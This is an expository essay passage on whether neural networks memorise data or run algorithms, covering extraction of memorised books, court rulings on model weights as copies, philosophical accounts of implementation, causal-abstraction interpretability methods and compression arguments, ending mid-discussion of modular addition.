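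Extraction can overestimate or underestimate how much a network has memorised. A network can correctly continue some texts it has never seen. When Morris and colleagues trained networks on a large enough set of web texts without duplicates, they could extract training texts about as often as texts the networks had never seen. They concluded that generalisation explained all the successful extractions in this case. Generalisation alone does not explain the extraction of the books, as the tests on new novels show.

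In other cases, extraction misses information that is in the weights. Morris and colleagues could extract nothing from some networks, although the loss test still identified the training texts with a score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When Cooper and colleagues lengthened the prompt from 50 tokens to 800, the share of *Beloved* they could extract rose from 12.5% to nearly 80%. Requiring every token to match also leaves out slightly altered copies, which one would expect from a lossy store. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) found substantially more memorisation when its measurements included these copies.

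### Why some texts are memorised

Repetition is an important reason models memorise some passages. Popular books are quoted all over the internet, so a passage can appear many times in the training data even if the whole book appears only once. Cooper and colleagues found that models from different companies had memorised the same two parts of *Beloved*, both of which contain famous quotations. Microsoft's Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, could still continue a few passages from a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates. Those passages were widely copied quotations, including some from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

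Controlled experiments show the effect more directly. *FictionalQA* (2025) trained existing models repeatedly on newly written documents about invented subjects. The models learned to reproduce the ends of these documents exactly, but almost never did so for similar documents left out of training. *Hubble* (2025) inserted known passages into training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens and trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. The same passages were harder to recover when they made up a smaller part of the training data, an effect the researchers call dilution.

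A book's popularity can't fully explain how much of it a model memorises, because popularity is the same for every model. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 49.1% of *The Alchemist*, while DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models of about the same size had memorised only 3.9% and 5.8%. Meta's newer models also tend to memorise more than its older ones of similar size, although Meta trained all of them on Books3. Cooper and colleagues point to training choices, such as whether developers remove duplicates, but say it is not fully understood why models memorise some texts and not others.

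### Whether the weights are a copy

In November 2025, a Munich court ruled that weights can contain copies in the legal sense, in a case brought against OpenAI by the music rights society GEMA over nine German songs, as AFP's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI* (2025) reported. The court found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics. According to PwC's *LG München*, the judges considered it irrelevant that the model held the lyrics only as probability values, and ruled out chance because the lyrics were too long and complex. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* reports that the case was pending at a higher Munich court as of September 2026. One critique, *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, cites the figure of 3.6 bits per weight as evidence against the model storing the songs. That argument is weak, since a chorus that takes 100 bits to encode would need the capacity of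 only about 28 weights. The critique's objection that some of the evidence was as short as a 25-word chorus is stronger. By comparison, Cooper and colleagues required an exact match of 50 tokens, or roughly 38 words.

A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London rejected a copyright claim by Getty Images against Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, reports the court's finding that the model's weights had never contained or stored infringing copies of Getty's photographs. Getty had not argued that they did; it argued that the law doesn't require an infringing copy to contain a copy at all, as Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects* explains. The judge therefore didn't have to weigh rival measurements of the weights' contents, and her finding about one image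 generator doesn't contradict the Munich court's finding about song lyrics in a language model. She gave Getty permission to appeal, and Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* listed the appeal as pending in May 2026.

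## What it means for a network to run an algorithm

A function only specifies which output goes with each input, so two algorithms can compute the same function by different steps. The philosopher David Chalmers (1996) gives an example in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* One machine outputs zero for every number it receives. Another tests whether the number is prime, then outputs zero either way. An engineer could make the second machine report primes by changing only its last step, but would have to add an entire prime test to the first.

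### Two senses of "algorithm"

In the broad sense, an algorithm is any procedure, even lookup, which retrieves a stored answer. In the narrow sense, the word covers only general algorithms, which have intermediate steps and give correct answers on cases that were never stored.

Suppose a machine has to add three digits from 0 to 9. It could store the answers to all 1,000 possible sums and look each one up. Or it could store the 100 sums of two digits, plus the 190 results of adding one more digit to a partial sum between 0 and 18. The second method needs only 290 entries, and it can answer 7 + 8 + 9 without having stored that sum. It still uses tables, but it can reuse the partial sum of 15 for 7 + 8 + 2 or 6 + 9 + 9. Generality is relative to a set of cases, so this machine is general for sums of three digits even though it can't add 40.

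In the broad sense, every network runs an algorithm, even one that has random weights or has only memorised its training set. Someone who thinks networks contain only data can accept this, so the broad sense makes the dispute between Zakai and Guest's group trivial. In the narrow sense, a network runs an algorithm if it computes intermediate results that it can reuse on new cases. Only experiments on a particular network can show whether it does, and the answer may differ between tasks.

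If the network answers new cases correctly, it isn't just using a table of its training cases. But researchers can't tell from the outputs which two of the three digits it added first. To find out, they need to define what it means for a step in an algorithm to correspond to something inside a network. Philosophers struggled with this question long before anyone asked it about language models.

### Can a rock run a program?

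In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object runs every finite-state automaton, a simple kind of program that moves between a limited number of states by fixed rules. He used this claim to argue against the theory that anything running the right program has a mind, since the theory would then imply that rocks have minds.

In Chalmers's retelling, Putnam's argument concerns a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. The rock's exact physical condition never repeats, because radiation and gravity from outside keep changing it slightly. If its conditions during the seven minutes are *s*₁ to *s*₇, Putnam defines a physical state *a* as "*s*₁, *s*₃, *s*₅ or *s*₇" and a state *b* as "*s*₂, *s*₄ or *s*₆". The rock then goes through *abababa*, which matches the automaton's ABABABA. Grouping the same conditions differently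 would match a different automaton, so the rock runs that one too. The philosopher John Searle similarly claimed that, under the right interpretation, his wall runs the word processor WordStar.

Chalmers replied that Putnam's mapping fits only what actually happened, but it must also support counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. To run the automaton, the rock would have to go from *a* to *b* however it got into *a*, even if conditions around it had been slightly different. It would also need states for every transition in the automaton's rules, including those that never came up between 12:00 and 12:07.

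This rules out the rock, but Chalmers himself showed that it doesn't rule out enough. Any object that contains a reliable clock and a dial still counts as running every automaton that takes no input. If the automaton has inputs and outputs, the object must produce the right outputs, but beyond that it needs only a dial and a record of its inputs so far. Each history of inputs leaves the record in a different state, so a mapping can assign to that state whatever state the automaton would have reached. The machine that always outputs zero would therefore run the prime-testing automaton if someone attached a dial and a recorder to it. A giant lookup table that lists an output for every series of inputs might also qualify, and then there would be no difference between lookup and a general algorithm.

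Chalmers's solution was to consider computations whose states have several parts. Each part must correspond to its own region of the physical system, and the system must behave correctly for every combination of values the parts can have. A system could fake this only by storing its whole history in every part. With three parts, it would triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps. Chalmers admits that such impossibly large systems still meet his definition. He also thinks the requirement of separate regions may be too strict, because computers with virtual memory move their variables around.

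The computer scientist Mark Bishop replied in *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002) that, over a limited time, any open system matches a single run of a program, which is a weaker claim than Putnam's. Even if he is right, researchers can run a neural network as many times as they like, on any input, and set any number inside it to any value.

### Swapping a partial sum

Causal abstraction is a theory of when an algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system. Its requirement is much like Chalmers's, and researchers can directly test whether a network meets it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with an imaginary network that adds three digits, *x*, *y* and *z*. The hypothesis is that the network computes *x* + *y* at one internal location, *L*₁, keeps *z* at another, *L*₂, and then adds the two values.

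To test this, an experimenter runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and records the numbers at *L*₁, then runs it on (1, 2, 3) and partway through overwrites *L*₁ with the recorded numbers. This is called an interchange intervention. If the hypothesis is right, *L*₁ now holds 4 + 5 = 9 instead of 1 + 2 = 3, so the output should change from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12.

A single correct output doesn't show that *L*₁ holds *x* + *y*. The output would also be 12 if *L*₁ held *y* + *z* (11 + 1) or *x* + *z* (10 + 2). Recording the numbers from (4, 0, 9) instead would distinguish these possibilities. The output should then be 7 if *L*₁ holds *x* + *y*, 10 if it holds *y* + *z*, and 15 if it holds *x* + *z*. If *L*₁ holds the whole sum, as it might in a network that looks up each triple, the output should be 13.

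For the hypothesis to be exactly right, the network must give the predicted output for every pair of inputs:

output for (*x*, *y*, *z*) with *L*₁ from (*x*′, *y*′, *z*′) = *x*′ + *y*′ + *z*

Swapping *L*₂ instead must give *x* + *y* + *z*′. There are 1,000 possible inputs, so a complete test of *L*₁ takes a million swaps. For larger tasks, researchers try a sample of swaps and report the share in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. They call this share interchange intervention accuracy.

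An older method, called probing, trains a small model to read a value such as *x* + *y* from the numbers inside a network. But a network can carry information it never uses. Geiger and colleagues constructed a network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output. A swap would reveal this because the output wouldn't change.

An experimenter still has to decide which numbers in the network correspond to which variable. *Causal Abstraction (2023)*, a fuller account of the theory, describes three steps for turning a network into an algorithm. The researcher ignores the neurons that correspond to nothing in the algorithm, groups the rest so that each group stands for one variable, and translates each group's continuous values into values of its variable. Grouping neurons this way often fails in trained networks because the same neurons contribute to several variables. Researchers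 then rotate the activations into new coordinates, each a weighted mix of neurons, and swap some of these coordinates instead of whole neurons. Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find the rotation whose swaps best match the algorithm.

Real networks match algorithms less neatly than the imaginary one does. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, until it could perfectly add three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, each from 1 to 10. The swaps showed that the model still kept the three numbers separate up to layer 4 and had added all of them by layer 11. In the layers between, no partial sum fitted perfectly. The sum *x* + *y* fitted best, probably because the model has no access to *z* when it processes *y*. The researchers concluded that the model represents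 different quantities for different inputs, and they got a better match by combining several algorithms.

They also tested the hypothesis that the model adds all three numbers in a single step. This hypothesis matched the model perfectly at every layer, but only because it has no intermediate step that could be wrong. We therefore learn little from a high score when the proposed algorithm includes almost no detail about what happens inside the model.

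Geiger and colleagues had earlier compared two trained networks on a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Both networks got more than 99% of their training examples right. On new examples, the one based on the language model BERT scored 88%, while the other, an older type of network called an LSTM, scored 46%. Using swaps, the researchers found that the BERT network partly followed an algorithm that compares the sentences phrase by phrase, but they found no such structure in the LSTM. We would expect this if the LSTM had mostly memorised its training examples. But a comparison of only two networks can't show that the algorithm caused the difference in scores.

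### When the mapping does the work

A rotation is a very limited kind of mapping, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any mapping is allowed, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task, under fairly mild conditions. The most important condition is that different inputs never produce exactly the same activations in any layer. It must also be possible to list the inputs, some setting of each layer must lead to each output, and the network must have enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

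The result resembles Chalmers's example of the input recorder. If every input leaves a distinct trace in the activations, a complicated enough mapping can identify the input from its trace and then supply the algorithm's intermediate values for that input. The mapping then does much of the computing that the researcher wanted to find in the network.

Sutter and colleagues also found such mappings in practice. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, for example Juana and Kristi, then describes Kristi giving something to somebody. A language model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm they tested checks whether the giver is the first or second person named, and outputs the other name. They tried to match it to language models with 31 to 410 million weights, including untrained ones with random weights, which can't do the task. With a flexible non-linear mapping, the swaps in the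 untrained models matched the algorithm 100% of the time.

Linear mappings, which include rotations, gave much more sensible results. In the largest model, they came close to a perfect match only after full training, and the match improved roughly as the model got better at the task. These results are a reason to allow only linear mappings, but a researcher who does so may miss a real algorithm. Nobody has proved that networks store all their variables linearly, and researchers have found small networks that don't. Since allowing any mapping can lead a researcher to find an algorithm that isn't there, both choices carry a risk, which is the dilemma in the paper's title.

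The flexible mappings continued to work on new sentences with familiar names, but their accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues tested them on names they hadn't used to fit the mappings. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect mapping exists, not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples, or that a mapping learned this way will work on other inputs.

### Several algorithms in one network

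More than one algorithm can fit even a simpler mapping. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, a function that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Using simpler logical operations, a network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check separately for the two cases in which exactly one input is 1. The researchers counted 56 formulas for XOR that a network with three layers of computation could implement.

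The network was so small that they could search it almost exhaustively. They picked two of the possible algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that passed every interchange intervention. They found such groups for both algorithms, with 159 perfect mappings in total. They also searched in the opposite direction, starting with circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR when the rest is removed. They found 85 perfect circuits, and the neurons in each had an average of 536 consistent interpretations as logical operations.

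The problem got worse in larger networks. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had only one interpretation. In a larger network they trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

This is less damaging than Putnam's argument. Chalmers expected a physical system to run several computations at once, and he thought the idea of running a computation would be empty only if every system ran every computation. Méloux and colleagues found several algorithms that fit, but didn't show that every algorithm does. However, the explanations they counted differ in their intermediate steps, or in which neurons carry out the same steps, so they are not just descriptions of one process in more or less detail.

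XOR is also unusually easy for an explanation to fit, since it has only four possible inputs apart from the random noise the researchers added. A network trained on all four has no new cases left on which a wrong explanation could fail. Having more to compute seems to help, because the number of explanations fell when the researchers trained the same small network on up to four logical functions at once. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may not have the same problem, but think someone would have to show why it goes away.

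### What would count as evidence

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding and Icard accept Sutter and colleagues' theorem. They are willing to say that a network implements any algorithm that some mapping fits, because the mapping shows, at least in principle, how to control the network in terms of that algorithm. But they deny that every such algorithm explains what the network does, because a good explanation should also help people predict what the network will do on untried inputs or after more training.

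Their example is a child who is shown two shapes and two faces and asked whether the shapes match each other in the same way that the faces do. If the child compares the shapes, then the faces, and then the two results, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails with arrows, the method was not as general as it seemed. They cite similar evidence from language models, where linear mappings identified variables that helped predict whether a model would answer new versions of a question correctly. For example, a new version of a question about whether a price falls within some range might use a different currency.

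Although this reply leaves the word "implement" with very little meaning by itself, it saves the method and moves the argument to a question that experiments can settle. It also explains what is wrong with the mappings that Sutter and colleagues fitted to untrained models. Those mappings matched the algorithm perfectly on familiar names but did not generalize to new ones.

Méloux and colleagues suggest two responses to their result. A pragmatic researcher can accept several explanations as long as each makes correct predictions and helps people control the network. Physicists likewise accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results. A stricter researcher could require an explanation to account for every part of the network, including the parts a circuit leaves out. Choosing the smallest circuit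 doesn't work, because simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments.

The pragmatic response seems good enough for deciding whether a network runs a general algorithm. Even if two general algorithms fit the same network equally well, it isn't relying on lookup alone. The evidence should still meet three conditions:

- **The mapping is simple.** Rotations are a common choice, although no theory says exactly how much complexity is too much. A useful check is to fit the same kind of mapping to a copy of the network with random weights. If it fits just as well there, the algorithm comes from the mapping and not from training.
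- **Interventions have the predicted effects.** The experimenter should choose swaps for which rival algorithms predict different outputs, as with (4, 0, 9) above. The algorithm also needs intermediate steps that the swaps could show to be wrong.
- **It works on held-out inputs.** Both the network's answers and the mapping should hold up on inputs that played no part in training the network or fitting the mapping. These should differ in ways that matter to the algorithm, such as new names and not just new sentences about the same people.

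A network that adds three digits by looking up the whole triple would fail these tests. It could not reliably add a triple it had never stored, and no simple swap would consistently make it output *x*′ + *y*′ + *z*.

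## The argument that compression requires algorithms

Interchange interventions test whether a particular network runs a particular algorithm. Zakai's argument against Guest's group doesn't depend on any such experiment. It starts from their own description of a network as compressed data, and it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The training data are too large for the network to store whole, so it must hold them in compressed form.
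2. There are many ways to compress data, and the data do not settle which one a network will use.
3. Networks can in principle implement any algorithm, so they could use any of these ways.
4. Therefore, anyone who calls a network compressed data must still ask which algorithm compresses it.

Zakai's example is an imaginary chess network that scores a board by adding up the values of each side's pieces, with three points for a knight, five for a rook and so on. This simple algorithm works on boards that have never come up before. It is also a very lossy form of compression, because boards with the same pieces get the same score wherever the pieces stand. A white rook and two kings can be arranged on the board in 64 × 63 × 62 = 249,984 ways, including some illegal ones, and the network scores them all as a five-point lead for White.

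The rule also compresses the training data by giving them a shorter code. Suppose the data are a million boards, each labeled with the eventual winner, and the player with more points won 90% of the time. If each player won half the games, the labels take a million bits without a model and about 469,000 bits with this rule. A rule that also considered king safety might need fewer. A network could compress the labels with either rule, but the two rules would sometimes lead it to different moves.

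### Too large to store whole

The first premise holds for large language models, whose training text is far too large to fit in their weights. But it is false for some smaller networks, such as those that stored small sets of random strings completely.

A network too small to store all its training data could still keep a few examples word for word and lose the rest. This is lossy compression, but the only algorithm it needs is lookup. To show that networks do more than this, Zakai has to add that they do well on cases they can't have stored. He does so for chess, where games soon reach positions that are in no database.

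### Many ways to compress the same data

Chiang's file of a million sums is a good test of the second premise. A calculator program can reproduce the file and also answer sums that aren't in it. But suppose the file contains no number above 999. A program that adds correctly up to 999 and answers 0 for anything larger would reproduce the file just as well. We can't tell from the file which program is better, because they differ only on sums it doesn't contain.

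Zakai considers a network trained on the games of a player who looks two moves ahead. The network might learn to look two moves ahead too, or it might memorise the games. If it memorised them, it would seem to look two moves ahead in the positions from those games but play much worse in others.

The philosopher Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, provides an example with a real network. He trained about 700 weights on 262,144 points from a mathematical function that describes a landscape with a peak, ripples and a crater. A short formula with cosines and exponentials generates all of these values exactly. The network can't compute a cosine exactly, because each of its hidden neurons outputs max(0, *z*), where *z* is a weighted sum plus a constant. Its overall function is therefore a patchwork of linear pieces. In each region *k* of the input space, it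 has the form

*f*(*x*) = *A*ₖ*x* + *b*ₖ

Within the range of the training points, this patchwork is close to the true landscape. Far outside that range, the formula keeps rippling, but the network has only finitely many pieces, so its output eventually follows a straight line in any direction. Both compress the same numbers, but they give different values where there are no data.

One objection to this premise is that the final weights depend on more than the data. The data, the network's design, its starting weights and the exact training procedure together completely determine them, and Alice and Bob relied on this when they trained identical networks. Guest's group could point out that the engineers know all of these things, but the engineers can repeat the training without knowing what procedure it produced. Similarly, the rules of chess determine whether White can force a win from the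 opening position, but nobody knows the answer.

### What networks could compute and what training finds

Guest's group ask why thousands of units should be harder to understand than one. Part of Zakai's answer is that a group of units can compute things that one unit can't. For example, a single unit can't compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The unit multiplies the inputs by weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, adds a constant *b*, and answers 1 if the result is positive. It would need

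*b* < 0, *w*₁ + *b* > 0, *w*₂ + *b* > 0 and *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* < 0

Adding the two middle conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* > 0. Since *b* is negative, *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* is also positive, which contradicts the last condition. A single unit therefore cannot compute XOR, but three units in two layers can.

For his claim about all algorithms, Zakai relies on two kinds of theorem. Universal approximation theorems say that for any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error, some large enough network stays within that margin everywhere. But these theorems are about functions, and a function leaves open which algorithm computes it. One way to approximate a function is to divide its inputs into tiny cells and store an output for each, which is just lookup. This quickly becomes impossible. If all we know about a function of *d* inputs is that it has no very steep slopes,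 the number of weights needed for an error of *ε* grows roughly like

(1/*ε*)ᵈ

assuming that small changes to the function require only small changes to the weights. With an error of 0.1, ten inputs take around ten billion weights, and a tiny picture of 784 pixels takes a number with 785 digits. Real networks handle much larger pictures with far fewer weights, so the functions they learn must have some structure that makes a full table unnecessary.

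Another result is more useful to Zakai. A network can simulate any circuit of logic gates, and the number of neurons it needs grows only polynomially with the number of gates. So if a task has an efficient procedure, some network of manageable size can carry out that procedure.

The other kind of theorem concerns Turing completeness, the ability to carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory. A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can't repeat a step indefinitely within a single pass. For any algorithm and any size of problem, some network is large enough to do all the steps in sequence, but it may be too small for a bigger problem. Models that write out intermediate steps and read them back can compute for longer, until they run out of room for text.

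All of these theorems describe weights that exist in principle, but gradient descent might never find them. Freeborn describes an experiment in which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used a small set of even numbers to train a three-layer network to output the number it received as input. Weights that do this are easy to think of, since each layer only has to pass the number along. The trained network was right about nearby even numbers, but its answers for odd numbers were nonsense.

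Zakai admits that nobody knows whether training searches the space of all algorithms, and he uses this to argue further that experts don't understand networks. If language models do only statistics, he reasons, and they can also implement any algorithm, then all algorithms must be statistics, which is absurd. However, both claims can be true, because the first is about the networks that training produces and the second is about all the networks that could exist. Zakai allows for this gap between theory and practice.

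His main argument requires only a weaker version of the third premise, that training can reach at least two ways of compressing the data and no one knows in advance which one it will reach. Researchers can test this by training networks on the same data and comparing their algorithms.

### The program-synthesis hypothesis

Some researchers make the much stronger claim that deep learning works because training is an efficient search for simple programs that explain the data. They define a program as a procedure built from small steps, each of which uses only a few inputs, with some steps reused for different purposes. Without the limit on inputs, a single step could be a lookup table for the whole input.

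The theoretical ideal behind this hypothesis dates from the 1960s, when Ray Solomonoff worked out how to make predictions by considering every program that could have produced the data. Each program gets a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a program ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. No computer can run this method exactly, and even approximate versions take exponentially long. According to the hypothesis, gradient descent somehow arrives at similar programs without trying all the alternatives.

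If training tends to produce short programs, it should yield a general rule when one exists and a long list of memorised cases when none does. This would explain why, as Freeborn recounts, Zhang and colleagues found in 2017 that modern networks could fit random labels perfectly, yet still generalised well when trained on real ones. The hypothesis could also explain why larger networks often generalise better, although traditional statistics would predict overfitting, and why networks with different designs often develop similar internal representations.

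None of these findings is strong evidence by itself, because each has other explanations. A more direct test would be to look for algorithms in a representative sample of networks, including large ones trained on messy data. So far the clearest cases come from small networks trained on tidy tasks. Supporters reply that messy internals don't prove there is no program, since someone who measured a computer's transistors one at a time wouldn't find its software's subroutines either. That is reasonable, but if failing to find a program never counts against the hypothesis, supporters need to say what evidence would.

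They also need a measure of simplicity chosen before the experiment, because otherwise "simple" could come to mean whatever training finds. Researchers could then use that measure to check whether training favours the simpler of two solutions that fit the training data equally well.

It isn't clear what it means for weights to contain a program, because programs are discrete and weights can change by any amount. If someone gradually adjusted a network's weights until it went from clearly running one program to clearly running another, there might be no particular point at which the program changed. A definition would still leave unexplained how gradient descent, which takes small steps, finds good programs in a reasonable time.

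### Short rules that are wrong

Even if training finds short programs, they may not be the right ones. Freeborn argues that compression is "necessary but not sufficient" for what he calls systematic understanding. A system has this if it contains a model that tracks some property of the world and can use the model to make predictions that don't depend on luck or memorised cases. The definition leaves out human psychology so that it can apply to machines. Such understanding comes in degrees. Tycho Brahe could predict the positions of planets over short periods from his observations, but Johannes Kepler understood more because he could derive them from a model with elliptical orbits.

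Freeborn uses the two-part code to explain why compression is necessary. A hypothesis compresses the data only if its description, plus whatever it leaves unpredicted, takes fewer bits than the data alone. A lookup table fails this test because it grows with every example. But the result also depends on how the hypothesis is encoded, as it did for the CIFAR-10 networks. Freeborn specifies the shortest possible code, which nobody can calculate in general.

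He uses shortcut learning, in which an image classifier relies on a texture or background that happens to go with the right answer, to show that compression isn't sufficient. If almost all the cows in the training photographs are standing on grass, "grass means cow" is a short rule that compresses the labels well, but it will fail for a cow on a beach.

Freeborn says that such a system compresses noise rather than signal. But the grass isn't noise in the usual sense, because it would also predict cows in new photographs from the same source, so an ordinary test set wouldn't reveal the problem. The problem is that the rule stops working when circumstances change, and Freeborn's definition does require a model to keep working through relevant changes.

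A preference for short programs may lead to shortcuts instead of the right programs, since a program that detects grass is probably easier to write than one that detects cows. Chiang's calculator example avoids this problem because the sums follow the rules of arithmetic without exception, but most training data aren't so regular.

### The database and its hidden search

According to a passage that Zakai quotes, Guest and colleagues think that databases and neural networks "exclusively house data". The best case for this view compares a network to a JPEG file and the program that displays it. The program is a decoder with a public specification, and the file holds the content. JPEG isn't mysterious just because we don't know what is in a particular photograph. Similarly, a network's architecture is a decoder that engineers designed, its weights are the content, and its input is a query. Guest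 and colleagues can then say that engineers know the mechanism, and that whatever they don't know about a network is a fact about its content.

They also compare a library of paper documents with a digital version searchable with a query language such as SQL. They think the documents are the interesting part, rather than the paper or the query language. Zakai agrees, but only because people already understand SQL and because SQL is separate from the data.

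He imagines a database of chess positions, each stored with the player who won from there. The developer then adds a search without telling the users. When a position isn't in the database, the program looks at all possible moves two levels deep. If every line leads to a win for the same player, either in the database or by checkmate, it reports a win for that player. Otherwise it reports a draw. The users can't tell from an answer whether it came from the database or the search.

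This search has a weakness that can't be found by reading the stored games. If each player has about 30 legal moves, there are about 900 positions two levels down, and the program reports a draw if even one of them lacks a recorded win. It would therefore call most unfamiliar positions draws, even if White were a queen ahead and had won every similar game in the database. Someone who didn't know about the search could look for it by deleting a stored position and asking about it again. If the answer changed from a win to a draw, they would have learned something about how the program handles missing positions.

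In Zakai's example, a developer wrote the search, whereas training determines both a network's content and its method of retrieving that content, and both are in the same weights. The architecture specifies the multiplications, but not which inputs to treat as similar or whether to look two moves ahead. A JPEG decoder, by contrast, applies the same procedure to every file, whatever the file contains.

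A defender of the database view could reply that the network retrieves similar cases and interpolates between them, which may require only a simple fixed rule. Freeborn describes a dispute over whether networks interpolate. Balestriero and colleagues counted a prediction as interpolation only if the new input lay within the region enclosed by the training inputs, and showed that this almost never happens with more than about 100 dimensions. The AI researcher François Chollet instead suggested that natural data lie on a much thinner, curved surface within the space of possible inputs, and that networks interpolate along this surface. Freeborn thinks both are probably right. But to interpolate along the surface, a network must first transform its inputs so that points close together on the surface end up near each other, and it learns this transformation in training.

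A trained network can still be called a database if the method it has learned counts as part of its contents. A spreadsheet file, for example, is still a file when it contains macros, which are small programs. But anyone who wants to know what the spreadsheet will do has to read the macros. Likewise, calling a network a database doesn't imply that it contains only data to understand.

### When a program is also data

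The example of the spreadsheet raises the question of whether there is any real difference between programs and data. In computer science, the same string can be both. A universal machine *U* takes a program *p* and an input *x*, and gives the output that *p* would give:

*U*(*p*, *x*) = *p*(*x*)

The universal machine reads *p* as part of its data. A text editor treats Karpathy's 200-line file as text, while a Python interpreter runs it as a program. The interpreter is also a program, stored as data on a disk until the processor runs it.

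A network's output likewise depends on its weights *w* and its input *x*. The weights can be viewed as data that the architecture reads along with the input, or as a program, because fixing them determines a function from inputs to outputs. This is true even if the architecture is not a universal machine but an interpreter for a very limited language, such as one without loops.

The boundary can also move when we change the interpreter. In a programming language with the whole of *Harry Potter* built in, a program that prints the book could be one word long. In Python, the program would have to include the book in some form. For any two languages *A* and *B*, the length of the shortest program for a string *x* satisfies

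*K* in *A* ≤ *K* in *B* + *c*

where *c* is the length of an interpreter for *B* written in *A*. This constant doesn't depend on *x*, so it matters little for very long strings. But in the example, *c* includes the compressed text of *Harry Potter*, so for that book it makes all the difference.

Guest's group can't rule out an algorithm in the weights by calling them data, because the weights are also a program for the architecture. Random weights are such a program too, so Zakai's side can't claim a discovery by calling trained weights a program. With the interpreter fixed, we can still ask how long the program is and whether it contains steps that work for new inputs, and the answers don't depend on whether we call the weights data or a program.

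One can also separate the regular part of a string from its accidental details. The Computational Complexity blog post *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023) replied to Chiang that ChatGPT is more like concentrated orange juice than a blurry picture. Training removes the randomness from human writing, as a juice factory removes water, and the model adds randomness back when it writes. Many Wikipedia articles are possible on any topic, and an ideal model would pick a good one at random, without having to reproduce the existing one.

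The mathematical version of this idea is the Kolmogorov structure function. Instead of a program that prints the string *x*, we look for the shortest program *p* that describes a set of *m* strings including *x*, such that

|*p*| + log₂ *m* ≈ *K*(*x*)

Here |*p*| is the length of the program, and log₂ *m* is the number of bits needed to pick *x* out of the set. Suppose *x* records 1,000 tosses of a biased coin, with 100 heads in no particular order. A very short program can describe the set of all sequences with 100 heads in 1,000 tosses, and picking out *x* takes about 464 more bits. The program captures the regularity in *x*, while the extra bits record which tosses happened to be heads. If the set contained only *x*, the program would have to include that record too, which amounts to memorising the string.

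So even an ideal compression of this kind stores the regularities in a program. But no algorithm can find the best *p* in general, and Computational Complexity adds that the program must also run efficiently, so real models will sometimes make mistakes. They also keep some of the accidents, since Llama 3.1 70B reproduced *Harry Potter* almost word for word. A reader commented under the post that Chiang's comparison still works if the "original picture" is the knowledge and grammar in the text rather than its exact words.

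### Whether the two views are equivalent

With the third premise weakened, Zakai's argument supports his conclusion for large networks that do well on new cases. Describing such a network as compressed data does not explain how it compresses the data, which is a question about algorithms. The answer could be mostly lookup, which counts as an algorithm in the broad sense. However, Zakai also claims that the two views are equivalent, and that everything he says about algorithms can be restated in terms of data without fundamental change.

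The second premise counts against this. If the same data can lead to different algorithms, a person could know every training example and still not know which algorithm the network uses. We also can't recover the data from the algorithm. A network could learn from many different collections of games that a knight is worth three points and a rook five, so we can't tell from those values which games it was trained on.

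Zakai could answer that by "data" he means the data as compressed by this particular network, including the method of compression. The two views would then be equivalent, because both describe the same weights. But the claim would be much less interesting, since the training data don't determine the method. Guest's group also seem to mean something else. In their comparison with a library, the interesting part is the documents, which a person can read without knowing anything about the network.

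## When a rule is cheaper than a table: modular addition

Training data usually don't determine how a network will compress them. But for some tasks, a rule is so much shorter than any list of examples that compressing the data well amounts to finding the algorithm. The best-studied of these tasks is addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. The numbers run from 0 to 112, and sums of 113 or more are reduced by 113, so 100 + 20 is 7.

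### The length of the table and of the rule

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. Each answer takes log₂ 113, or 6.82 bits, so a table of them all takes about 87,000 bits, and a training set with 30% of them takes about 26,000. Since *a* + *b* equals *b* + *a*, nearly half of the table is redundant. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) uses this to reduce the 9,409 sums modulo 97 to 4,753. The same reduction modulo 113 leaves 6,441 answers, or about 44,000 bits.

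In Python, the rule is (a+b)%113, which has nine characters and takes 72 bits. That count assumes Python, which has addition and remainders built in. A neural network has no instruction for either. It also receives each number as a separate symbol, a list of 112 zeros and a single 1, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4. The weights have to supply the order of the numbers as well as both operations.

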